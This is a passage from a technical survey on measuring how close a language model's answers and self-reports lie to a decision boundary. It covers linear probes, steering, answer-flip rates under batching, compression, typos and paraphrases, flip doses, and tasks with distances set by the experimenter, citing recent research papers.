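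The probe's boundary is the set of points where w·h + b = 0. With two numbers per hidden state it is a line, with three it is a plane, and "plane" is also a convenient name for it in thousands of dimensions. If two points lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other shows that w times their difference is zero, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest path from h to the boundary therefore runs along w. If D is the signed length of that path, its endpoint satisfies the boundary's equation:

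w·(h − D w/‖w‖) + b = 0

Since w·w = ‖w‖², this simplifies to w·h + b = D‖w‖, and so

D = (w·h + b)/‖w‖

Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ‖w‖ = 5. The hidden state (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and a probe distance of 4. The hidden state (1, 0) has a score of −2 and a distance of −0.4, so it lies on the other side of the boundary.

Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary and all distances to it unchanged. A weaker regulariser usually gives larger weights and therefore more extreme scores. So a probe's log odds are not the model's own log odds of refusing, which come from sampling or logits.

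### What changes the order of cases

Multiplying every hidden state by 10 and rewriting the boundary in the new units makes all distances ten times as large but keeps the cases in the same order. Scaling each coordinate separately also preserves the order. Dividing the second coordinate by 4 turns the hidden state (3, 4) into (3, 1) and the weights into (3, 16). The scores remain 20 and −2, but ‖w‖ rises to 16.3, so both distances shrink by the same factor, to 1.23 and −0.12. Because the units of probe distance are arbitrary, researchers can express distances in standard deviations over a fixed set of cases.

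Training a new probe on the rescaled hidden states can give a different plane, because a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have much influence, and the regulariser penalises large weights. Even a slight tilt in the plane can change the order of cases, as three invented hidden states show.

| Hidden state | Distance with w = (3, 4), b = −5 | Distance with w = (4, 3), b = −5 |
|---|---|---|
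| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| (0, 3) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first two cases swap order and the third falls on the other side of the boundary, although the planes are only 16 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between the two weight lists is 0.96. Cosine is a common measure of how similar two directions are, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The choice of layer also matters. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes' weights had an average similarity of 0.81 among layers in the last 30% of a model, but only 0.18 between the first 30% and later layers.

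The mix of labels in the training set affects b. If the set contains nine refused requests for every one the model helps with, logistic regression sets b about log 9, or 2.2, higher than it would with a balanced set. In the first example, this would move the hidden state (1, 0) from −0.4 to +0.04, across the boundary. Adding a constant to every distance does not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of cases. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 1 and a misplaced zero, which would make an accurate model appear to have a displaced report criterion. One remedy is to plot the share of refusals against probe distance and move the zero to the point where the share is one half.

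### Reaction times and the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain activity, because a classifier can find information that the brain does not use. Their distance-to-bound approach uses reaction times to test whether the brain uses the information. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (2025) explains that activity close to the boundary represents weak evidence, so the person should take longer to categorise what they see than when the activity is far from it. If reaction times fall as distance increases, researchers conclude that the information matters for behaviour. The test is useful because reaction times are not used to train the classifier.

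*Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* describes two experiments of this kind by Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues. People judged as quickly and accurately as possible whether objects were animate, meaning able to move themselves. One experiment used brain scans of responses to 92 faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The researchers found a boundary between animate and inanimate objects using linear discriminant analysis, which also separates two classes with a plane. An object's distance from this boundary predicted reaction times.

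*Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (2015) used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to compute a new boundary at every time point, both for people performing the task and for people who saw the objects while distracted. Distance from the boundary predicted reaction times throughout the period when the classifier could distinguish the two categories.

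Distance from an animacy boundary might partly measure shape, because animals tend to have different shapes from artefacts. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) point out in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* that earlier experiments had not controlled for visual features such as shape. When they used objects whose shape was unrelated to animacy, reaction times still correlated with neural distance.

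Reaction time isn't useful for a language model's single-token answers, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Researchers can instead use the log odds from repeated sampling or the logit margin. Language model probes can have the same confound. If harmful requests in a training set are longer than harmless ones, a refusal probe may partly measure length.

### Whether the boundary is the model's own

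Cho and colleagues tested their correctness boundary in several ways on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave the model each question with a correct or incorrect answer supplied, and read the hidden state at the answer's last token. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

In one comparison, a simpler rule separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the linear probe. The rule averages the hidden states of each class and assigns a new answer to the class with the nearer average, or centroid. Within eight dimensions chosen to separate the classes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.773 and the centroid rule 0.771. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two classes differ mainly by a shift in their average. The points equally far from the two centroids form a plane, as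 the linear probe's boundary does, so the choice of classifier seems to matter little for finding the boundary.

The choice of measure can matter more for distance. Suppose the centroids are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. The hidden state (1, 0) is 1 unit from this line, and (2, 3) is 2 units away. But the centroid score depends on how much closer a state is to one centroid than to the other, which is 2 units for (1, 0) and only 1.08 for (2, 3). The two measures put each state on the same side of the boundary but disagree about which state is closer to it, and this can happen even when their AUROCs are nearly equal.

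High accuracy also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. To test whether it does, Cho and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states as it ran. Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56% of 617 held-out questions wrongly. Moving the hidden states 5 units along the probe's direction, towards "correct", lowered the error rate to 52%, and moving them 5 units the other way raised it to 61%. The difference between the two was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the probe's. Across six models, the difference for the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

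The direction therefore has some influence on the model's answers, but the influence is modest given the probe's AUROC of 0.94 in this model. The experiment also doesn't locate the boundary, because the push doesn't depend on b and would have worked equally well with a parallel plane far away. An individual answer's flip dose, the smallest push that changes it, tests location more directly.

In another test, Cho and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the hidden states of five models, and detection fell to chance. They rightly describe the direction as necessary for detecting correctness, but the test measured only what a probe can read. It doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer questions.

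The labels that Cho and colleagues use also concern facts about the world. In four models, semantic entropy and the model's own probability that an answer was true had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA, far below those of the probes. On three ordinary question sets, the model's own probability did about as well as the centroid rule. Cho and colleagues attribute the low TruthfulQA scores to the test's focus on misconceptions that models assert confidently.

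A truth probe is unsuitable for many self-reports. Suppose a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, and someone asks whether it would give that answer. The accurate report is "yes", but a probe trained on factual correctness might place the case far on the "no" side, and the report would then count as an error far from the boundary. For a self-report about behaviour, the probe's labels have to come from the model's behaviour.

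### A different plane for each task

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe's plane stays the same across different kinds of question. They trained probes on seven question sets, on topics including general knowledge, biology and maths, and labelled each case by whether the model's answer was right. For most pairs of sets, the cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.5. One exception was a pair of general-knowledge sets with a cosine above 0.7, where probes trained on one set worked well on the other. For other pairs, performance usually dropped substantially when a probe trained on one set was tested on the other.

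They overstate the separation by describing the directions as orthogonal, or at right angles, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of the Qwen model they used, two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a sign that the directions share something. The angle also only partly explains the failures, since its correlation with the drop in performance was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Still, planes 60 degrees apart are not interchangeable for measuring distance, given the effect of a 16-degree tilt in the invented cases.

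Azizian and colleagues also changed the regulariser to one that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The new probes were no less accurate than the old ones. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of their non-zero coordinates. A researcher therefore has at least two planes for the same task that are similarly accurate but may give different distances, and can't use accuracy to choose between them.

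Cho and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, and 0.18 to 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, so many of its distances would have the wrong sign. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the model's internal state still contained the information needed to separate correct from incorrect answers.

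Training on several sets at once raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it still performed clearly worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The results may differ because Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues let the models write them and included maths problems among their tasks.

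Larger models may have more consistent planes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. That is enough to show some shared structure, but a distance measure needs a much higher standard. They also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes on this randomized model had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real one, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

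A refusal probe trained on questions about weapons may give meaningless distances for medical requests. Researchers should train the probe on the same mixture of requests as the self-report study and check that the share of refusals rises with distance within each type of request. They can also train several probes on random subsets of the data. If a request falls on different sides of the boundary for different probes, the sign of its distance is unreliable.

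### A boundary the answer does not follow

A probe with nearly perfect accuracy can still measure distance from the wrong boundary. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier step in the conversation with a wrong one. They tested four models, including one both with and without a chain of reasoning, and trained probes to tell corrupted conversations from clean ones.

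The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 in every model. Measures based on output probabilities, such as entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens, did much worse, and the best of them reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The probes also had AUROCs above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from their training data, which makes it less likely that they only detected particular wrong numbers.

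The models' statements did not reflect this information. Without a chain of reasoning, no model expressed doubt in 258 responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

But the probes did not predict which final answers would be wrong. In conversations with a planted error, the model sometimes recovered and sometimes gave a wrong final answer to a problem it had solved without the error. The probe's score separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of conversations the probe flagged fell from nearly all to about a third, without a matching gain in accuracy.

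Goel and colleagues claim only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it to produce its answer. The word "Knowing" in their title suggests more than this. The boundary between clean and corrupted conversations is easy to find, but it differs from the boundary between right and wrong final answers. A confidence report is about the final answer, so distance from the corruption boundary cannot show whether the report was a close case.

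### Axes with a known threshold

An experimenter can avoid this mismatch by making the probe's threshold the state boundary by definition. The neurofeedback study described earlier, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* by Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), works this way. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all its tokens at one layer, and computed the activation a = w·h along a chosen axis w. They then took the median activation θ as the threshold, and labelled a sentence 1 if its activation was at or above θ and 0 if it was below. The signed distance is exact:

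D = (a − θ)/‖w‖

The model's report on a new sentence is the sign of the logit margin between "1" and "0". Each case therefore has a known distance from both the state boundary and the report criterion.

One axis, the moral axis, came from a logistic regression that separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered from most to least variation in the activations. Llama-3.1-8B learned the moral axis fastest and reported it most accurately, and it was more accurate on early principal components than on late ones. A logistic regression with full access to the hidden states did much better than the model. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and that they monitor an axis better when it has a clear meaning and the activations vary widely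 along it.

They compared accuracy across axes, layers and numbers of examples, but did not break it down by distance from the threshold. This is a pity, because the result for late components might be an effect of distance. Suppose that activations along an axis follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the model's report depends on the activation plus random noise with standard deviation s. The share of wrong labels is then

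arctan(s/σ)/π

The error rate is 10% if σ is three times s, 25% if they are equal, and 40% if σ is a third of s. Even with equally good access to every axis, the model would do worse on axes with little variation, because more cases would lie close to the threshold. Plotting accuracy against D for each axis would show whether the curves coincide.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to produce a given label, and found that the models could shift their activations along some axes. A smaller shift occurred even when the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the instruction before it. Probe distance therefore depends on the surrounding conversation as well as the case, so a distance measured in one context may be wrong in another, including after a self-report question.

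### Predicting the activation from the words

A model could also label these sentences correctly without access to its activations. Judging morality would often be enough on the moral axis, and on the other axes the model might pick up a different property of the text that correlates with the labels. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation in two ways.

For the moral axis, the researchers shuffled the acceptable and unacceptable labels before training the probe. The resulting axis is arbitrary, but a model that could read its activations might still report where they fall along it. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

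For the principal components, probes trained on input embeddings matched or exceeded the model's accuracy when given the same number of examples, in both Llama-3.1-70B and the 8-billion-parameter model. Input embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Each probe received the average of these embeddings over a sentence, so it had no information about word order or about anything the model had computed.

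The result was the same for belief dominance. When a prompt suggested a false answer, models had labelled the strength of the true or false answer as low, middle or high with 42 to 54% accuracy. Probes given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the question or the misleading claim, reached 48 to 57%.

Singh and colleagues show that success on these tasks is not evidence of privileged access, but they don't show that the models used the words alone. A model with some access to its activations could have scored the same. The results with shuffled labels can also be interpreted in two ways, because Ji-An and colleagues had already proposed that models can monitor only some axes, and an arbitrary axis might not be one of them.

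Singh and colleagues raise a related problem for concept-injection experiments like Lindsey's. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done fairly well at telling injections from normal trials, often classified these as injections too. When the models were given a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Their reports may have followed the boundary between ordinary and unusual states rather than the one they were asked about, between injected and uninjected states.

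Breaking the neurofeedback results down by distance would not settle whether a model has access to its activations. A model that estimated its activation from the words would also make most of its mistakes near the threshold, where a small error in the estimate changes the label. The informative sentences are those where the embedding probe predicts one side of the threshold and the measured activation lies on the other. If the model's labels follow the activation in these cases, it must be using information that the embedding probe lacked. That information could still be the meaning of the whole sentence, so a better comparison is another model of similar ability given the same labelled examples.

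## Checking a distance measure against answer flips and known distances

The measures described so far use different units and sometimes disagree about which cases are close. With any of them, though, a small change should move a close case across the boundary more often than a distant one, so researchers can check a measure by making small changes and counting how often the answer flips. They can also test it on cases whose distance they have set themselves.

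Which answer to watch depends on which distance is being checked. To check distances from the state boundary for refusals, one changes the request and sees whether the model still refuses it. Watching the answer to "Would you refuse this request?" would check distances from the report criterion instead.

### Flip probability as a common scale

Suppose a case has a margin of size g, and a change shifts the signed margin by a random amount that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The answer flips if the shift goes towards the boundary and is larger than g. The probability of this is

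P(flip) = Φ(−g/s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is the inverse of the function z in Gondil's formula for d′ and is unrelated to the squared margin that Liang, Wu and colleagues also call Φ.

| Size of the margin | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5s | 31% |
| s | 16% |
| 2s | 2.3% |
| 3s | 0.13% |

This puts all the measures on one scale. A researcher can group cases by the value of a measure, apply the same kind of change to all of them, and find the flip rate f in each group. The distance in units of s is then −z(f). If cases with a logit margin of 4 nats and cases with a probe distance of 1.5 both flip 2.3% of the time, both values mean a distance of 2s. Flip rate plotted against signed distance should peak at zero. A peak at +1 would mean the measure's zero is in the wrong place, which can happen with a probe trained on unbalanced labels.

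Under the formula, a case with a margin of 2 nats flips 2.3% of the time if s is 1 nat, but 31% of the time if s is 4 nats. The margin therefore ranks cases by flip probability only if the shifts are of similar size in all of them. If they are not, the flip probability is more relevant to a margin-for-error argument, which is about how easily the answer could have been different.

Even an exact distance cannot predict every flip, since the shifts are random. If margins are spread evenly from 0 to 4s, about 10% of cases flip, and the exact margin predicts which ones with an AUROC of 0.88, so 0.82 is a good score for a measure on such cases.

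The change used in the check should also differ from the one that defines the measure. If the distance comes from repeated sampling, more samples of the same prompt will agree with it apart from sampling error, so they can't test whether the measure is right.

### The same prompt in a larger batch

The smallest change is to the batch size, with the text kept the same. Servers process several prompts together in a batch to save time. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round their results, a different order gives slightly different logits. A model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

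Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a small Qwen model's most likely next token. They ran each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed the most likely token in 62 of 32,640 decisions, while running the texts alone a second time changed none. All 62 flips were among the 1,405 decisions where the gap between the two highest logits was below 0.05, so 4.41% of those decisions flipped.

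The normal model gives roughly the right figure. In another run with the same number format, the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.0105. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, the formula predicts an average flip rate of 8%. But about half the shifts were exactly zero, because rounding removed the small differences. If the other half are normally distributed and the overall standard deviation is still 0.0105, the prediction falls to 6%.

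These numbers are for the float16 format. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, the shifts were eight times as large, and one in a thousand exceeded 0.375. The sign of a margin smaller than that may therefore depend on how many other prompts shared the batch. No answers flipped in 32-bit arithmetic.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also looked for factors that might predict the size of the shifts, including batch size, position in the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Among the factors they tried, only the number format changed the typical size by more than about 30%. This is good evidence that s is nearly constant for batching, which is why the margin predicts these flips so well.

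They then changed the margins directly by fine-tuning a model with a penalty on small gaps between its two leading tokens. On grade-school maths problems, this cut token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The share of written solutions that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. This share is much higher than the rate of token flips because one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it.

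Answers can stay the same under batching even when the internal state is close to the boundary. For texts of 512 tokens, one model's logits did not shift at any batch size tested, probably because the software happened to add the numbers in the same order every time. For texts of 384 tokens, they did shift at batch sizes of 8 and 16. A researcher who uses batching as a check first has to confirm that it changes the logits.

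### Compressed copies

Compression makes a model smaller, for example by removing some of its weights or storing them with fewer bits. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies with the 19 open models they came from. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and counted how often their most likely next tokens differed.

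A decision flips when the copy's margin has shifted towards the boundary by more than its original size. Among decisions with small margins, the median share of shifts that went towards the boundary was 50.4%, which supports the assumption that the shifts have a mean of zero. If they are also small and unrelated to the margin, then

flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the shift) / 2

where ρ is the share of decisions per nat of margin close to zero. Suppose 10% of decisions have margins below 1 nat, evenly spread, and the average shift is 0.2 nats. About 1% of decisions will then flip. The formula explains why two sets of requests can have very different flip rates under the same change. The set with more cases near the boundary has the higher rate, even if each individual case is just as stable as a case with the same margin in the other set.

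Felicio also found that the flip rate can be estimated from total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Averaged over a text, total variation was nearly equal to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. In a later test, the ratio fell below one on computer code for two new models, so counting flips is safer where possible.

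Some flips in Felicio's data happened because a third token overtook the top two. The gap between those two does not capture this risk. For a preference among several options, it would be better to measure the gap between the chosen option and each of the others, or the log odds of the chosen option against all the rest.

A compressed copy is strictly a different model, so its flips are weaker evidence of how easily the original could have answered differently. They are still useful for testing privileged access, because a lightly compressed copy is the kind of nearly identical model Song and colleagues used for that test. Anyone with open weights can make one with little compute.

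### Typos and paraphrases

Changes to the text are usually larger. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen and Gemma models multiple-choice questions in French, then removed apostrophes, removed accents, or added typing errors. The lighter edits changed up to about 5% of the words and the stronger ones up to about 10%. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin, here the difference in probability between its two most likely options.

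Between 63% and 97% of the flips from correct to incorrect fell in the lowest-margin group, depending on the model and the strength of the edits. If margin made no difference, that share would be 25%. For Qwen3-8B, the stronger edits turned 115 of about 2,485 correct answers into wrong ones, flipping roughly 16% of the answers in the lowest group and 0.9% of the others. Flips were least concentrated in the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, which also had a noticeable number in the second-lowest group.

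These figures leave out flips that started from a wrong answer. In Qwen3-8B, the stronger edits changed 5.9% of all answers, but only 3.4% went from correct to incorrect. A study of self-reports about what a model will answer should count every flip, because wrong answers also have a distance to the boundary.

Typing errors generally did more damage than missing accents or apostrophes. So with real edits, s depends on the kind of edit and probably also on which word it changes. A typo can shift the margin a long way if it falls in a word that decides the answer, but may do nothing elsewhere. As a result, answers flip at large margins more often than they do under batching.

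Paraphrases change more words but should keep the meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, asked models that read chest X-rays whether a finding was present, then rephrased the questions. Their main model was a version of Google's MedGemma already trained to answer more consistently. It still changed its answer to 114 of 861 questions under at least one of about five paraphrases. Entropy from a single run predicted which answers changed, with an AUROC of 0.82. With only two possible answers, the unsigned margin would predict the changes equally well. The AUROC was almost the same on a second set of X-rays, and 0.83 with a model built on a different design.

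Some rewordings should change the answer. For example, "Can you rule out an effusion?" and "Is an effusion present?" should get opposite answers. Excluding rewordings that change the question's meaning made almost no difference here (0.827), because they accounted for few of the flips.

A case counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each one independently flips a case 2.3% of the time, five will flip it at least once in 11% of cases and twenty in 37%. Reporting the share of paraphrases that flip the answer avoids this. Flip prediction can also be accurate for a model of little clinical use. Before fine-tuning, one model's entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.95, but the model answered "yes" to 90% of the questions and rarely flipped because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Reports of flip prediction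 should therefore always include the flip rate and the share of answers on each side.

### Flip dose

One can also increase the change until the answer flips, rather than apply a fixed change and count flips. The smallest change that flips the answer is the flip dose, which for text might be the number of edited words. Yu and colleagues' stronger versions keep all the edits of the lighter ones and add more, so a question whose answer first flips in the stronger version has a larger flip dose than one whose answer already flips in the lighter version.

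The change to a hidden state h is a push along a unit vector v. When the answer is a single token, the search works as follows.

1. Run the model on the case and record its answer and logit margin LD.
2. Add αv to the hidden state at one layer, starting with a small α, with the sign that moves the margin towards zero.
3. Double α until the answer flips or α reaches a limit fixed in advance.
4. If the answer flipped, search between the last two values by halving the interval until the dose is precise enough.

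If the margin LD changes by k nats per unit of push, the flip dose is about |LD|/|k|. A case with a margin of 4 nats and a slope k of 4 has a flip dose of 1, while a case with a margin of 2 nats and a slope of 0.5 has a flip dose of 4. The second case is closer to the boundary by margin but four times as far away by flip dose.

The formula for flip probability explains how the two measures relate. Let ∇LD be the gradient, the list of slopes along every coordinate of h. The smallest dose over all directions is |LD|/‖∇LD‖. If one instead adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the margin shifts with a standard deviation of s = σ‖∇LD‖. Then

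g/s = |LD|/(σ‖∇LD‖) = (smallest flip dose)/σ

The smallest flip dose therefore measures distance in units of s, at least while the pushes are small enough for the slopes to stay constant. It corrects for some cases moving more than others under the same push.

Choosing which direction to push the hidden state in is harder. In a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the slope along the gradient, so a random push has to be at least 64 times as long as one along the gradient in most cases. Neither kind of push is obviously a "small change" in the sense of the margin-for-error principle. A direction with a known meaning, such as one from ordinary harmless requests to harmful ones, is easier to interpret. But Cho and colleagues' steering results suggest that pushing along even a very accurate probe's direction may move the answer only a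 little.

Large pushes can also make the model produce garbled text, which is neither a refusal nor help, so counting it as a flip would give a false dose. Researchers should record these cases as having no flip within the limit, which makes the dose right-censored, as some of Bahuguna's margins were. They should also repeat the search with random directions. If a random push of the same length flips the answer just as often, the dose reflects how fragile the model is in general, and the chosen direction adds no information. For long responses, researchers need several samples at each dose, and the flip dose is the push at which half of them fall on the other side of the boundary.

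### When flips add something to the margin

If a measure predicts flips well, one could instead use the flips themselves as the distance. This requires extra runs for every case, and the best test of whether the extra runs are worthwhile comes from image classifiers. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, including a 2-degree rotation, a slight blur and some noise. They scored consistency by how often the predicted label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed.

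Their question was whether consistency predicts if the label is correct. In one group of classifiers, the score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the margin on the unchanged image. They also give a reason. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. If a change flips the label, some other class has caught up with the original one. The original class's logit must have fallen, or the other's risen, by at least the margin in total, so

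margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

Consistency can therefore be more informative than the margin only if Δ contains further information about the case. On clean images, it contained almost none. Among images with similar margins, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, and adding both Δ and label stability to the margin improved prediction by 0.003.

The result changed when something had distorted the margin. With noisy images, classifiers were often confidently wrong, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring the image was the most useful single check, because it removes some of the noise that produced the wrong answer. Kalita and Singh also tested attacks, in which an algorithm changes each pixel slightly to make the classifier confident in a wrong label. Consistency distinguished attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the highest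 class probability. An attacker who also optimised for stability could defeat this check, but far fewer of those attacks changed the label.

For a language model, flips should similarly be most useful where there is reason to distrust the margin, such as when it is read after a long chain of reasoning, or perhaps when someone has optimised a request to get past a refusal. For a short answer to an ordinary question, a few flips to check the margin on a sample of cases are probably enough.

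Kalita and Singh also have a method for finding cases that are safely far from the boundary. It uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past data with a guaranteed error rate. Here is a simplified version for a yes-or-no answer.

1. Take n cases and apply the same set of changes to each.
2. For each case, record the largest shift in the margin, in either direction.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate β. Sort the shifts from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 99 cases and β = 5%, this is the 95th.
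4. Call a new case clear if its unsigned margin is larger than that value.

The probability that a new case counts as clear and still flips under one of the changes is then at most β, because a flip requires a shift at least as large as the margin. The guarantee holds without anyone knowing the correct answers, but only if the new cases resemble the old ones, so a threshold set on questions about cooking might fail on questions about chemistry. Kalita and Singh's version was very cautious. With β at 5%, it certified 23% of images, and only 0.02% of all images were both certified and flipped. A study of self-reports could use such a threshold to define its group of distant cases, where error clustering predicts almost no errors.

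### Distances set by the experimenter

Answer flips test whether a measure ranks cases correctly, but the changes may be unusual in some way. A second check uses cases whose distance is known from how they were constructed, such as the contrast tasks of Kumaran and colleagues and the neurofeedback labels of Ji-An and colleagues. This check can mislead because the experimenter sets the distance from the task's boundary, where the correct answer changes, while a self-report is usually about the model's own boundary, where the model's answer changes.

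In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The distance from the task's boundary, where the two quantities are equal, is the difference between their base-10 logarithms when both are in the same unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is log 1.1 − log 1.2, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high at large distances and fell sharply near zero.

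By itself, this suggests that the model converts both quantities correctly, with some noise. To test this, Sasaki and colleagues computed the model's margin, the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers. For a small Qwen model comparing metric lengths, the true distance explained 69% of the variation in this margin over all questions, but only 2% among questions with a true distance of at most 0.2. Among these close questions, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation.

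Part of the drop from 69% to 2% is unavoidable, because the true distance hardly varies within this group and so cannot explain much of the variation there. But the success of the crude cues shows that the model's margin varied a great deal among these questions, for reasons largely unrelated to the true distance. In the example, the larger number favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m. If one cue outweighs the other, the model may be far from its own boundary on a question that lies almost exactly on the task's boundary.

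If the model confidently picks 110 cm every time and reports that it would, its self-report is correct and its internal state is far from the boundary. Plotting self-report errors against the true difference in length would still put this case in the group with the smallest differences.

The two boundaries may match better when a model adds numbers. *The Shape of Addition*, by Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), examines how a Qwen model adds three ten-digit numbers. To write a digit, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, which is the sum of the nearest of those columns divided by 10, plus the sum of the next divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the potential for the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with normally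 distributed noise and then rounds down.

The chance of a mistake would then follow the flip formula, with g as the distance to the nearest whole number. At a potential of 1.98, an error of only 0.02 gives a carry of 2 and makes the digit one too high, while at 1.51 a mistake is unlikely unless the noise is large. Wen and colleagues report this pattern, with errors frequent just above and below whole numbers and rare in between. The hidden states also seem to be arranged in order of the potential. This would make addition a good place to test flip doses. If the account is right, a push towards a higher carry should change the digit at a smaller dose when the potential is 1.95 than when it is 1.5.

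A similar experiment could use engineering limits. A steel rod with a cross-section of 100 mm² that yields at 250 newtons per mm² can carry 25 kilonewtons, so the task's boundary is at 25. An experimenter could describe the rod with loads from 5 to 45 kilonewtons and ask the model each time whether it would approve the design. But the model might stop approving at 15 kilonewtons, in keeping with the safety factors that engineers use. A load of 20 is then 5 below the physical limit but 5 above the model's approval limit. For the self-report "Would you approve this design?", the distance has to be measured from 15, which the experimenter can find in the same way as for the coloured drawings.

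Preferences have no correct answer, but experimenters can train a model to have particular ones. For example, they could invent a rule for choosing between flats that gives 3 points for each step of extra light and 2 for each step of extra quiet, then fine-tune the model on choices that follow it. The difference between two flats' total points is the intended signed distance from the boundary. Because the rule is arbitrary, the model cannot report it by repeating common opinion, and experimenters can train two copies of the same model on opposite rules.

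The model may not learn the rule exactly, however. To find out what it learned, one can offer it many pairs in separate conversations and fit

log odds of choosing A = w₁ × (difference in light) + w₂ × (difference in quiet)

Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for light and 3 for quiet. Flat A has one more step of light than B and one less of quiet. The intended utility difference is 3 − 2 = +1, which favours A, but the learned difference is 2 − 3 = −1, which favours B. If the model says it prefers B, the report is true, although it contradicts the training rule. Scoring it against the intended weights would wrongly count it as an error. Such false errors would all lie near the intended boundary, where a small difference in weights is enough to change the sign, so they would look just like error clustering.

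### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure depends mainly on what the researcher can access. Some interfaces return only text, and others also return log-probabilities for a limited number of tokens. Access varies between models from the same company and can change, so the current documentation for the exact model is worth checking before designing a study. Reading hidden states generally requires open weights.

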